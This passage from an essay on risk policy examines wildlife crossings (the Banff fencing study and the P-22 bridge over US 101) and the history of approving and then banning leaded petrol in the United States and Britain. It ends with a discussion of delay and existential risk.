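Ford, Dorsey and colleagues (2022), in *A before-after-control-impact study of wildlife fencing along a highway*, compared 17 kilometres of newly fenced highway in the park with 17 kilometres not yet fenced, using records from the six years before the work and the six years after it. Collisions with hoofed animals fell by 96 per cent on the fenced stretch, from 0.96 to 0.04 per kilometre per year, and by 6 per cent on the unfenced stretch.

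Ford and colleagues subtract the second percentage from the first and credit the fence with a 90 per cent reduction. This probably understates its effect. If collisions would have fallen by 6 per cent anyway, the fenced stretch would have had about 0.90 per kilometre without the fence. It had 0.04, so the fence prevented about 96 per cent of them. At a second site outside the park, where collisions on the unfenced stretch rose, this calculation gives about 75 per cent, compared with their 82. The fence there was much shorter, so more animals may have walked around the end, and there were no park staff to herd strays off the road.

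Managers fenced the more dangerous stretches first, so the comparison isn't a true experiment. A stretch chosen after a few bad years will often improve even without a fence. That could explain a small improvement, but hardly one this large after six years of high numbers.

The study found no clear change for carnivores. Only 31 of the 376 recorded collisions involved them, too few to detect a moderate effect, and black bears can climb the fence.

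### P-22 and the bridge over the 101

Highways also do harm that drivers can't see. Animals that won't cross a busy road are cut off from mates, and small, isolated groups inbreed. Parks Canada says the effects on a grizzly population may take as long as 50 years to measure. A fence without crossings would satisfy drivers who only want to avoid hitting an elk, but it would make this isolation worse.

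Biologists who tracked mountain lions near Los Angeles with GPS collars for decades found that roads largely confined the animals to separate patches of land. One of the worst barriers was US 101, which carries about 300,000 vehicles a day through Agoura Hills. The resulting genetic isolation was a hard subject for a campaign raising money for a bridge, but people could follow the story of P-22, a mountain lion who had crossed freeways and settled in Griffith Park, in the middle of the city. KSL's *Over a freeway near Los Angeles, animals can roam safely* describes how he became a local celebrity and the star of the campaign.

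The campaign fits Wilson's account better than Birkland's. Beth Pratt and other campaigners spoke for a large number of people who liked the idea but would never have organised by themselves. P-22 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because there was no sudden disaster. The fundraising drive began about ten years before the bridge opened, and construction started in April 2022, eight months before veterinarians put P-22 down after a car had probably hit him. Thousands of people attended his memorial service, but his death can't explain the state's earlier decision.

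California supplied $58.1 million of the bridge's initial budget of about $92 million, and private donors gave more than $34 million, according to Scripps News' *A $92 million-plus bridge just for wildlife?*. Most of the private money was a $25 million grant from Wallis Annenberg's foundation, and the bridge is named after her. About 6,000 members of the public also donated. The public supplied much of the pressure for the bridge but, apart from taxes, a fairly small part of the money.

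The cost later rose by about 24 per cent to $114 million. The bridge also opened most of a year later than Governor Gavin Newsom's office had projected in *World's Largest Wildlife Crossing on Track to Open by Early 2026*. The official opening was on 2 December 2026.

No mountain lion had crossed by the opening, though a camera had filmed a coyote crossing in November and biologists had detected a female mountain lion with two kittens in the hills nearby. Wary species at Banff took up to five years to start using new crossings, so the lack of mountain lion crossings is not a sign of failure. Officials don't expect the bridge to increase the number of mountain lions, because the animals fight over territory and already occupy the suitable land. They hope new arrivals will breed with the local animals and make the population more genetically diverse, but it will take years to check whether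 this happens.

### How many collisions a crossing has to prevent

Huijser and colleagues worked out how common collisions must be before a fence or crossing saves more than it costs. If *A* is its yearly cost per kilometre, *c* the average cost of a collision and *r* the share of collisions it prevents, it breaks even when the road has

$$k = \frac{A}{r\,c}$$

collisions per kilometre per year beforehand. The number it must prevent is simply *A* divided by *c*.

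In 2009, Huijser, Duffield and colleagues put the average cost of hitting a deer at $6,617, in 2007 dollars. Their update, *Cost–benefit analyses of mitigation measures along highways for large animal species* (2022), raised it to $14,014, in 2020 dollars, for vehicle repairs, injuries and deaths. Cars had become more expensive to repair, and the researchers used a much higher official value for preventing a human death, $11.6 million instead of about $3.3 million.

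The updated cost of a fence with an underpass every two kilometres and escape ramps for trapped animals is $25,388 per kilometre per year, spread over 75 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent. At $14,014 per deer collision, the fence must prevent 1.8 collisions per kilometre per year to cover its cost. Since it prevents 86 per cent of collisions, it breaks even on a road that would otherwise have about 2.1 per kilometre per year.

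The update also includes what people say they would pay for an animal to exist even if they never see it, which comes to $5,075 for a deer. Counting this lowers the number of collisions that the fence and underpasses must prevent:

| Animal | Collisions to prevent per km per year, counting repairs, injuries and deaths | The same, also counting the animal's existence value |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 1.8 | 1.3 |
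| Elk | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Moose | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The number depends heavily on the discount rate, as the figures did in Breyer's table of lives saved. For deer, counting only repairs, injuries and deaths, it is 1.3 at a rate of 1 per cent and 3.1 at 7 per cent.

The fenced stretch in Banff prevented only about 0.9 collisions per kilometre per year, but more than half involved elk. At the updated prices, it saved roughly $30,000 per kilometre per year in repairs, injuries and deaths. That is more than the yearly cost per kilometre of a fence with underpasses ($25,388), but slightly less than that of a version with an overpass every 24 kilometres ($32,030). Ford and colleagues calculate that fencing pays for itself in about a year, but they count only the cost of the fence, $60,000 per kilometre, and not the crossings.

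The Annenberg bridge can't pay for itself by preventing deer collisions. Spread over 75 years at 3 per cent, $114 million comes to about $3.8 million a year before any maintenance. To cover that, the bridge would have to prevent about 270 deer collisions a year, or 200 if the calculation includes the existence value of deer. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would lower these numbers somewhat, but they would still be far too high for one crossing. Of the ten North American road sections that Huijser and colleagues list, the one with the most deer collisions had 3.4 per kilometre per year.

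The economic case for the bridge therefore depends on the value of mountain lions. Huijser and colleagues give no figure for them, but estimate that a collision costs about $54,000 if it kills a gray wolf and about $4.2 million if it kills a grizzly, including the costs to drivers. If a mountain lion is worth as much as a grizzly, saving one a year would cover the cost of the bridge. If it's worth as much as a wolf, the bridge would have to save about 70 a year, several times as many as live in the Santa Monica Mountains. These estimates are too far apart to show whether the bridge was worth building.

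### Whether appealing animals draw money from better sites

The price of the Annenberg bridge would pay for about 150 kilometres of fencing with underpasses, including 75 years of upkeep, at 2020 prices. On roads with 3.4 deer collisions per kilometre, that would prevent about 440 collisions a year. People who mainly want to protect drivers and deer should therefore prefer the fences.

This doesn't show that P-22 took money away from those roads. Annenberg and the 6,000 smaller donors gave because of this project, and many would probably not have paid for a deer fence in another county. The state's contribution is a more reasonable worry, because it came from general conservation funds that could have gone to other habitats. Whether that was a loss depends on what else the state would have bought, and on whether the bridge encourages more crossings, as campaigners hope. One group is already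 working with state transport officials to plan a bridge for bighorn sheep in the Mojave Desert.

Caring more about a mountain lion than about a deer may be a value like those Kahan defended, and existence values include it. It isn't a mistake that experts can correct. But public attention misses animals that people might care about if they noticed them. In some countries' surveys, amphibians made up as much as 70 per cent of the vertebrates that traffic killed. Huijser and colleagues observe that road agencies mostly protect species large enough to endanger drivers or seriously threatened with decline by traffic, and that official records usually cover only large mammals. Frogs don't damage cars, so an agency that chooses sites from crash reports will miss the places where most of them die.

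### How far the example reaches

Wildlife collisions are easier to manage than many other risks, partly because the harm is local. An agency can fence one stretch of road, compare it with the next and fix the design if it fails. By the time Californians were raising money for their bridge, engineers also had decades of results from Banff. Colorado has since reported 91 per cent fewer wildlife collisions on part of Interstate 25 after building underpasses, fences and a large overpass.

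The public helped create the demand for wildlife crossings, but experts did much of the work. Ecologists discovered the harm from isolation, helped choose the sites and designs, and measured the results. Campaigners could demand action for P-22's relatives, but they needed biologists to tell them that a fence alone would make things worse. These cases are good evidence that public pressure can get experts' ideas adopted, but they give little reason to think the public can do without experts.

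Opposition to the crossings was also weak. In Banff, people argued fiercely about widening the highway, but no industry stood to lose its business because of an underpass. Taxpayers each paid a little, and construction firms gained contracts. Wilson's theory predicts a much harder fight when one industry would bear most of the cost, as with leaded petrol. Some risks also fail to meet several of the six conditions.

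## How leaded petrol was approved and then banned

When leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, it met hardly any of the six conditions for a public-driven fix. There were other ways to improve petrol, but drivers couldn't see the lead in exhaust, and nobody was measuring it in the blood of people who lived beside busy roads. An expert committee cleared the additive in 1926. Governments took about 50 more years to start removing it. Campaigners have often claimed the credit for its removal.

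### A profitable cure for engine knock

Early car engines suffered from knock, which happens when some of the fuel explodes before the flame reaches it. Knock wastes power and gets worse as engineers compress the fuel more to make an engine stronger. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol cured knock. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that a penny's worth was enough.

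GM's researchers had also been studying ethyl alcohol since 1916, and a blend with 10 to 20 per cent alcohol prevented knock just as well. But anyone could sell alcohol, while GM could patent the use of lead. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive under a name that left out the word "lead".

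Company spokesmen later told the government that they had no substitute, but Kovarik's documents show that they knew of several. It is less certain whether alcohol could have matched lead on price. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company quoted 10 to 20 cents a gallon for alcohol. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of a 10 per cent blend would have cost one or two cents, and it would have replaced some of the petrol. But Ford was GM's main competitor, and its figure may have been optimistic.

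Scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the federal Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, one official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on the industry's data. When the surgeon general, who led the service, asked about health effects, Midgley admitted that nobody had collected experimental data but was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

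GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. This is stronger evidence than critics who allege regulatory capture usually have, but it shows company control over research rather than regulation, because the bureau didn't regulate petrol.

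### The refinery deaths and the 1925 hearing

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and some became violent. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 seriously ill out of 49 workers. Kovarik gives five deaths in one place and seven in another. Men had also died at GM's site in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. In 1925, a campaigner put the total for the three sites at 11, while Kovarik's highest figures add up to at least 19.

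This was a focusing event, and New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places soon banned sales of leaded petrol. But the men had breathed or touched the concentrated chemical, so their deaths showed little about the danger from diluted lead in exhaust. The Bureau of Mines published its findings the day after the fifth death and called the danger of lead building up in streets "seemingly remote". Critics, including Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading authorities on lead, pointed out that the bureau had ventilated the animals' cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate.

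The surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, called a hearing in Washington on 20 May 1925. More than 100 people came, and it lasted one day. Frank Howard of Ethyl described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petrol. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. He wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it. Most of the public health specialists thought a ban would be unfair without proof of harm.

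Ethyl suspended sales that month, and participants at the hearing asked Cumming to appoint a committee of medical experts, paid only from public funds. Hamilton was delighted that university scientists would now decide rather than the industry.

### What the 1926 committee could and couldn't know

The committee had about seven months and studied 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 77 had driven cars on leaded petrol for about two years and 57 had worked with it in garages and filling stations. Another 57 drivers and garage workers had used only unleaded petrol. The remaining 61 worked in factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. The committee found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of poisoning from petrol. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, as long as regulations controlled the distribution and use of the fuel.

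That conclusion was weaker than it sounded. If none of the 134 men exposed to leaded petrol had been poisoned, the highest rate of poisoning consistent with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the value of *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^{134} = 0.05$$

The study couldn't rule out that leaded petrol would poison about one in 45 people with the same exposure. It also included no children, and two years was too short to detect diseases that take decades to develop.

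The committee's estimate of how much lead people would breathe was worse. It relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which suggested that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine, 15 per cent went into the oil and only 15 per cent left through the exhaust. *Lead in the Environment* (1983), a report by Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, put the share released into the air at about 75 per cent. According to Kovarik, the test was wrong because lead builds up inside an engine only at first, and Ethyl had not run the engine for long enough.

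From these figures one committee member tentatively estimated that traffic would put 0.02 micrograms of lead into each cubic metre of street air. By the 1960s city air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre. Traffic had grown enormously, so error in the estimate explains only part of this fiftyfold gap.

The members knew their study was limited. They warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people, and urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The government never paid for it. Sales resumed in 1926, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

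The experts had very little power, which makes this a weak example of expert rule failing. Cumming had told the hearing that no federal law let his agency control interstate sales of leaded petrol, even if it proved harmful. Frances Kelsey could block thalidomide until she had better data, but this committee had to give an opinion by a deadline. Still, legal power might not have changed the result, because the committee accepted the company's figures on exhaust and an agency could have done the same.

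### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe was a young physician whom GM had hired in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at its plants. At the hearing he promised that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that "an actual hazard exists", but said it would not give up such a useful product on the basis of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb called this the Kehoe rule. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that the rule delayed controls on lead for nearly four decades.

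A promise to respond to evidence means little if the seller controls the evidence. After 1926 the Public Health Service left research to the industry, on Kehoe's advice. The lead industry built and equipped his laboratory, paid for most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Until the 1960s his group did most of the American research on lead in the general population, and people kept breathing leaded exhaust while others had to prove it was harmful.

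Some of Kehoe's findings were sound. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or even years, and found that their bodies eventually got rid of about as much as they took in. He concluded that absorbing lead is natural and that the body can cope with it. But a balance between intake and loss doesn't show that the amount in the body is safe. If someone takes in *I* micrograms of lead a day and loses a fraction *k* of the body's store, the store stops growing at

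$$S = \frac{I}{k}$$

If the intake doubles, the store doubles and settles again, possibly at a harmful level.

Kehoe also held that lead was harmless below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. That was roughly the level at which doctors could see symptoms, so he wasn't counting damage too slight for them to notice.

The one good argument for Kehoe's rule was that nobody can ever be certain that a substance is absolutely safe, as J. F. Cole wrote in comments printed in a 1975 book on lead. Taken literally, Henderson's demand that companies prove a product harmless would have kept every new chemical off the market. But the government could have required specific tests by independent scientists before sale. Kehoe's rule was also just as vague as Henderson's demand, since nobody had said how much evidence of harm would be enough.

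### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), made the first effective challenge to leaded petrol. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but stray lead from the air, his clothes and even his hair kept contaminating his samples. He learned to keep it out, and realised that earlier researchers had often measured contamination and reported it as natural lead.

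In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans had at least 100 times as much lead in their blood as they would naturally. He estimated that air naturally contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, about a two-thousandth of the level in American cities. Kehoe had found lead in everyone he tested and taken this as a sign that it was normal, but Patterson argued that all of them had been contaminated.

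This undermined the claim that typical lead levels were natural, but it did not prove that they were harmful. Patterson believed they were, and argued that obvious poisoning was only the extreme end of a range of effects. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, thought it was so wrong that the journal should print it to let others refute it.

Both men testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1966, where Patterson accused health agencies of neglecting their duty by working with the industry. He lost research funding over his stand and, according to Kovarik, nearly lost his job. His later measurements of Arctic ice supported his claim that people had caused most of the increase.

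The evidence that ordinary levels of lead exposure caused harm came mainly from studies of children. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, because lead stays in teeth long after it has left the blood. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests and in class, even after he allowed for differences in family background. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating the data, but two inquiries cleared him of misconduct.

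Someone choosing an expert in 1960 by credentials or by other specialists' opinions would have picked Kehoe. Of Goldman's five tests, only the one about interests gave a clear reason to doubt him. Scientists from outside the field had to correct its mistakes because nearly everyone inside it depended on the same source of money.

### Smog, catalytic converters and the courts

The Clean Air Act of 1970 did more than any other law to end leaded petrol in the United States, though it was mainly aimed at other pollutants. Congress passed it that December, eight months after about 20 million Americans, many of them angry about dirty air, took part in the first Earth Day. The act required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. The carmakers' best option was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over platinum to turn it into less harmful gases.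 Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol.

GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed petrol without lead. Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that a concentrated industry will usually defeat a scattered public. In this case, powerful industries were on both sides, which gave the public a much better chance.

In 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued two rules. One required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters, and the other limited lead in all petrol to protect people's health. The EPA had hesitated over the second until the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In October a federal appeals court gave the agency 30 days to decide. The resulting rule was to cut the average lead content from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 in 1979.

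Ethyl sued in turn, and in 1974 a panel of three judges voted two to one to strike down the limits as "arbitrary and capricious". In March 1976 the full court reversed this by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict an additive that "will endanger" public health. The majority held that this meant a significant risk, which officials could judge from incomplete and conflicting studies, without the proof of actual harm that Kehoe's rule demanded.

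Even without the health rule, the converter would probably have ended most use of leaded petrol. In a paper for the Oxford Lead Symposium, David Stroud calls the converter the main political driver of the phase-out in the United States. But people keep old cars for years, and forecasts for the EPA in the early 1980s suggested that leaded petrol would still make up 19 per cent of demand in 1990. The health rule affected how much lead those cars emitted in the meantime.

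### Lead trading and the 1985 analysis

President Reagan's administration came close to abandoning the health limits. According to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, the EPA proposed options that included abolishing the 0.5 gram limit. After public protests and a review of the medical evidence, the agency announced in August 1982 that the case for reducing lead was as strong as ever. The evidence by then included a national survey showing that average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in petrol lead.

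The agency also fixed a flaw in its limit of 0.5 grams of lead a gallon, which was an average over all petrol, leaded and unleaded. If four-fifths of a refinery's output was unleaded, the rest could contain 2.5 grams a gallon, so total lead didn't have to fall as drivers switched to unleaded. From November 1982 the EPA limited leaded petrol itself to 1.1 grams a gallon for large refiners, and most small refiners later had to meet the same standard.

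To lower the cost of meeting the limit, the EPA let refiners trade rights to use lead. For example, two refineries that each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol could each use 110 tonnes of lead. If one needed only 90 tonnes, it could sell the right to use the remaining 20 to the other, and together they would still use 220. If removing a gram cost the seller 1 cent and would have cost the buyer 3 cents, the trade would save $400,000. From 1985 refiners could also save unused rights for later, until the scheme ended in 1987. Trading made a strict limit cheaper to meet, but the limit itself reduced lead use. Trading could also leave more lead in the air where the buyers' petrol was sold.

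In 1985 EPA economists estimated what would happen if the limit fell to 0.1 grams a gallon. Their main figures for 1986, in 1983 prices, were:

| Effect | Benefit or cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Less high blood pressure and heart disease in adults | 5,897 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
| Savings on children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
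| Extra refining costs | −608 |

The net benefit was about $7.2 billion. Most of it came from about 5,000 fewer adult deaths, valued at $1 million each. The EPA did not rely on this estimate because the research linking lead to blood pressure was new. Without the benefits from lower blood pressure, the net benefit was still $1.3 billion, or about $3 of benefit for every dollar of cost. The estimate for children was probably much too low, since it left out the extra money they would earn as adults if lead did not harm their intelligence.

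Cost-benefit analysis supported a stricter limit on lead in petrol, largely because EPA staff had good data and a cheap remedy, although critics often see such analysis as a way of weakening safety rules. The limit fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996.

### The effect on blood lead and intelligence

In the mid-1970s American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996, according to Kovarik, the average was 3.6. The phase-out of leaded petrol seems to explain much of the fall, since blood lead also fell in other countries when they phased it out. It doesn't explain the whole fall, because food companies had also stopped using lead solder in cans and there was less lead in paint.

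In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies to estimate the effect on intelligence. The loss was steepest at low levels. An increase from 2.4 to 10 micrograms went with a loss of about 4 IQ points, and one from 10 to 20 with about 2 more. Their model implies that a child whose blood lead is 3.6 instead of 16.5 gains

$$2.7 \times \ln\left(\frac{16.5}{3.6}\right) \approx 4.1 \text{ IQ points}$$

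with a margin of error from about 2.5 to 5.7. One person would hardly notice four points, but across a whole population they roughly halve the number of people with an IQ below 70.

These figures assume that lead caused the whole difference. Poor families often lived near busy roads or in homes with old paint, and researchers may not have fully separated the effects of lead from those of poverty. New Zealand provides a check, because children there had high blood lead regardless of social class. In 2017 Aaron Reuben and colleagues reported on more than 500 people from Dunedin whose blood lead had been measured at age 11. Each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at that age was associated with an IQ score about 1.6 points lower at 38, after adjustment for childhood IQ, mother's IQ and social background.

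Global estimates are much rougher. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has said that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and saves $2.4 trillion. Researchers largely extrapolated these figures from results in a few countries, so the figures indicate that the benefit is very large but not its exact size.

### How Britain decided

In 1972 the British government announced that it would lower the lead limit in small steps, by voluntary agreement with oil companies. It aimed only to hold emissions at the 1971 level of 7,300 tonnes a year while traffic grew. The first step, from 0.84 to 0.64 grams a litre in January 1973, made no difference because refiners were already using less, and emissions rose to a record 8,400 tonnes. Further cuts proved hard to get by agreement, so from 1976 the government set the limits by law. Emissions didn't fall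 below the 1971 level until 1981. This was incremental policy as Lindblom described it, but Dror's objection applied, since small steps work poorly when the problem is growing.

Campaigners had already been opposing leaded petrol for years. According to a profile in The Independent, Jill Runnette, a housewife from Wimbledon who led the Campaign Against Lead in Petrol in the 1970s, got the issue onto the political agenda.

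In 1980 a government working party under Professor Patrick Lawther concluded that most people got more lead from food than from the air. It couldn't decide whether small amounts harmed children's intelligence, but still recommended reducing lead in petrol. In May 1981 the government announced a limit of 0.15 grams of lead a litre from the end of 1985, which would reduce emissions by about two-thirds. Ministers told Parliament that the limit would require more than £200 million of investment and cost a further £150 million a year (Hansard, 1982).

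The Campaign for Lead-free Air (CLEAR), which wanted lead removed from petrol altogether, came later. Its chairman, Des Wilson, dates the launch to 26 January 1982 in a *Spectator* article (Wilson, 1989). Stroud puts it a year earlier, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain's campaign to banish toxic lead from gasoline revs up* (1982) described the campaign as newly launched that February. The 1982 date means CLEAR can't take credit for the 0.15 limit.

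Godfrey Bradman, a property developer, founded CLEAR and gave it £250,000. Two weeks after the launch, *The Times* published a leaked letter in which the government's chief medical officer, Sir Henry Yellowlees, warned colleagues that lead in petrol was probably lowering the IQ of many children. Ministers were publicly dismissing this concern, which campaigners shared, when he wrote the letter.

Stroud cites polls from a book by Wilson in which 90 per cent of the public and 60 per cent of family doctors wanted lead-free petrol. Support was broad, but few people felt strongly enough to write to the government. Hansard (1982) records that the transport department received 82 letters in the first four months of 1982. The environment department had received 75 by 24 May, three-quarters of them from members of Parliament. CLEAR then asked its supporters to write, and Hansard reports another 130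 letters within weeks. Much of the campaign's strength came from its organisation and from 150 members of Parliament who shared its concern.

The British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, was more cautious. According to Hansard, the health minister, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the conclusions in its evidence were similar to the government's.

### The Royal Commission and the decision of 18 April 1983

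The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution was a standing body of independent experts, then chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood. It had planned to cover lead as one of several subjects in a wider report. Instead, it gave lead a separate report and published that first, because no other issue it was studying caused nearly as much public anxiety.

The commission based its case against leaded petrol on the narrow margin of safety. Signs of poisoning occasionally appeared at about 50 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and the average Briton already had a quarter of that. The commission knew of no other poison that was so widespread at even a tenth of the level that causes symptoms. It did not find that low levels of lead harmed children's behaviour, and thought any such effect was small and hard to separate from other influences. Petrol was not most people's main source of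 lead, but the government could control it centrally, and the commission found "no compelling arguments" for keeping lead in it. It recommended that all new cars run on unleaded petrol by 1990 at the latest.

With this reasoning, the commission avoided a dispute that research might have taken decades to settle. In Weinberg's example, engineers designed cleaner reactors, which made an argument about low-dose radiation matter less. The commission similarly showed that removing lead was cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the worst fears were wrong.

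The government accepted the petrol recommendations on the day the report appeared, 18 April 1983. According to Hansard (1983), the environment secretary, Tom King, still denied that there was conclusive evidence of harm to children's IQ. Wilson says the government took 30 minutes to accept the recommendations, compared with seven years to respond to an earlier report by the commission. Labour had already promised to remove lead from petrol, and a general election followed in June, so ministers had good reason to act before lead became a campaign issue.

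Wilson writes that Britain would not have decided in 1983 to go unleaded without Bradman's initiative. His claim about the date is plausible, since public concern had shaped the commission's programme and the transport minister was still getting letters inspired by CLEAR in March (Hansard, 1983). But he also implies that Britain would have had no unleaded petrol by 1989. This is harder to believe, because the United States and Japan had switched, Australia was about to, and German carmakers were asking their government to do the same.

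European law also limited what Britain could do alone. A 1978 directive stopped member states from setting a lead limit below 0.15 grams a litre. In 1985 they agreed that unleaded petrol would be on sale throughout the Community by October 1989. West Germany had pressed hardest for this, because its voters feared for their forests and wanted catalytic converters. Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989* describes converters as still almost unknown to the British public in 1989.

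British drivers were slow to switch to unleaded petrol until it saved them money. Unleaded made up only about 1 per cent of petrol sales in 1988, but its share rose to about a third by 1990 after the government widened its tax advantage over leaded petrol. General sales of leaded petrol stopped at the end of 1999.

### New Zealand, Algeria and the planes that still use lead

New Zealand didn't immediately follow Britain. Arthur reported in 1983, in *Britain bans petrol lead to protect children, but N.Z. not following suit*, that New Zealand still allowed 0.84 grams of lead a litre, the highest level in the world. Street dust in Christchurch and Wellington contained more lead than dust in Britain's biggest cities, but the Health Department wasn't persuaded. New Zealand removed lead from all its petrol in 1996. Its officials could read the same studies as the British, so evidence alone doesn't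 explain the 13-year delay.

More than 100 countries still used leaded petrol when UNEP began a campaign against it in 2002 with governments, companies and environmental groups. Much of the work was showing officials that they could afford to convert their refineries. In 2010 Innospec, formerly Octel and the remaining seller of the lead additive, admitted bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, and its filling stations ran out in July 2021.

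Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel, since the engines with the highest compression need it to prevent knock. These planes are the largest remaining source of lead in American air. The EPA formally found in 2023 that their emissions endanger public health. A 2024 law requires most American airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. California will ban the sale of leaded aviation fuel from 2031. Regulators have approved some unleaded replacements, but pilots and manufacturers disagree about whether these are safe for every engine and fuel system.

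### Who deserves the credit

Different people were decisive at different steps, and the order was not the same in the two countries with the best records.

| Step | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that lead was a danger | Patterson and Needleman | Mostly the same research |
| Getting politicians to act | Voters angry about smog | Runnette's campaign, then CLEAR |
| Making removal attractive to industry | Catalytic converters | Export markets and, later, European rules |
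| Forcing a decision | An environmental group's lawsuit and the appeals court | The Royal Commission, amid public pressure |
| Removing most of the lead | EPA limits, backed by trading and economic analysis | The officials' limit of 0.15 grams, then tax and European law |

Public pressure largely drove the American Clean Air Act, but it only partly explains the removal of lead from petrol. Few of the people who marched in 1970 were asking for unleaded petrol. They got it because the catalytic converters used to reduce smog didn't work with leaded petrol. The 1973 lawsuit also counts as public pressure, since litigants are part of the public. From 1976 on, though, agency scientists and economists did most of the work of removing lead, and public protest mattered mainly in 1982, when it helped to save their programme.

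The label suits Britain's 1983 decision better. Campaigners made lead a public issue, and an independent expert body then gave ministers a respectable reason to change their minds. But the earlier two-thirds reduction owed more to officials and the Lawther report than to campaigners. In New Zealand, the public doesn't seem to have pressed hard enough to overcome official indifference in the 1980s. In Algeria and most of the other countries that were late to ban leaded petrol, an international programme and refinery investment did far more than local protest to end its use.

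Public alarm can also lead to a good policy for a poor reason. Japan reduced lead in petrol faster than any other rich country after reports in 1970 that people living near a Tokyo crossroads had dangerous amounts of lead in their blood. Follow-up tests did not confirm the reports. By the early 1980s Japanese petrol averaged 0.03 grams of lead a litre, a fifth of the limit Britain was still working towards.

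## Risks that public pressure reaches too late or gets wrong

American filling stations first sold leaded petrol in 1923, and the ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Leaded petrol did great damage in those 73 years, but the country survived. Some other dangers might not allow such a long delay, or any recovery.

### What delay costs

Suppose that a hazard does the same harm, *h*, every year until someone fixes it after *T* years. The total loss is

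$$L = hT$$

If a hazard kills 1,000 people a year, each year of delay in fixing it adds another 1,000 deaths, for a total of 5,000 after five years and 73,000 after 73 years.

Now suppose that the hazard does nothing in most years but has a chance *p* each year of causing an irreversible loss, such as the end of civilisation. The chance that this happens before the fix is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

If *p* is, for illustration, 1 per cent, the total chance is about 5 per cent over five years and 52 per cent over 73. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity has about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.18 per cent a year, or 12 per cent over 73 years. Ord offered his figure as a rough judgment that could easily be several times too high or too low.

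An imperfect fix can help a lot if it comes early. Halving the 1 per cent annual risk after five years would leave a 32 per cent chance of disaster over the whole 73 years, about the same as removing the risk completely after 40 years. But as with reactor accidents, a decade without a disaster would hardly show whether the halving had worked, so Lindblom's official, who tries something and sees what happens, would learn almost nothing.

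### The case against trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that waiting for a disaster, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable" for such risks, because nobody gets a second try. People would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything had happened.

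Bostrom gave two reasons to expect societies to handle existential risks badly. Our habits and institutions developed through long experience of wars, epidemics and earthquakes, so we may not fear something unprecedented as much as we should. Protection from an existential risk also benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Wilson's theory of who organises suggests the problem is even worse, because many of the people who would benefit haven't been born and can't join a campaign.

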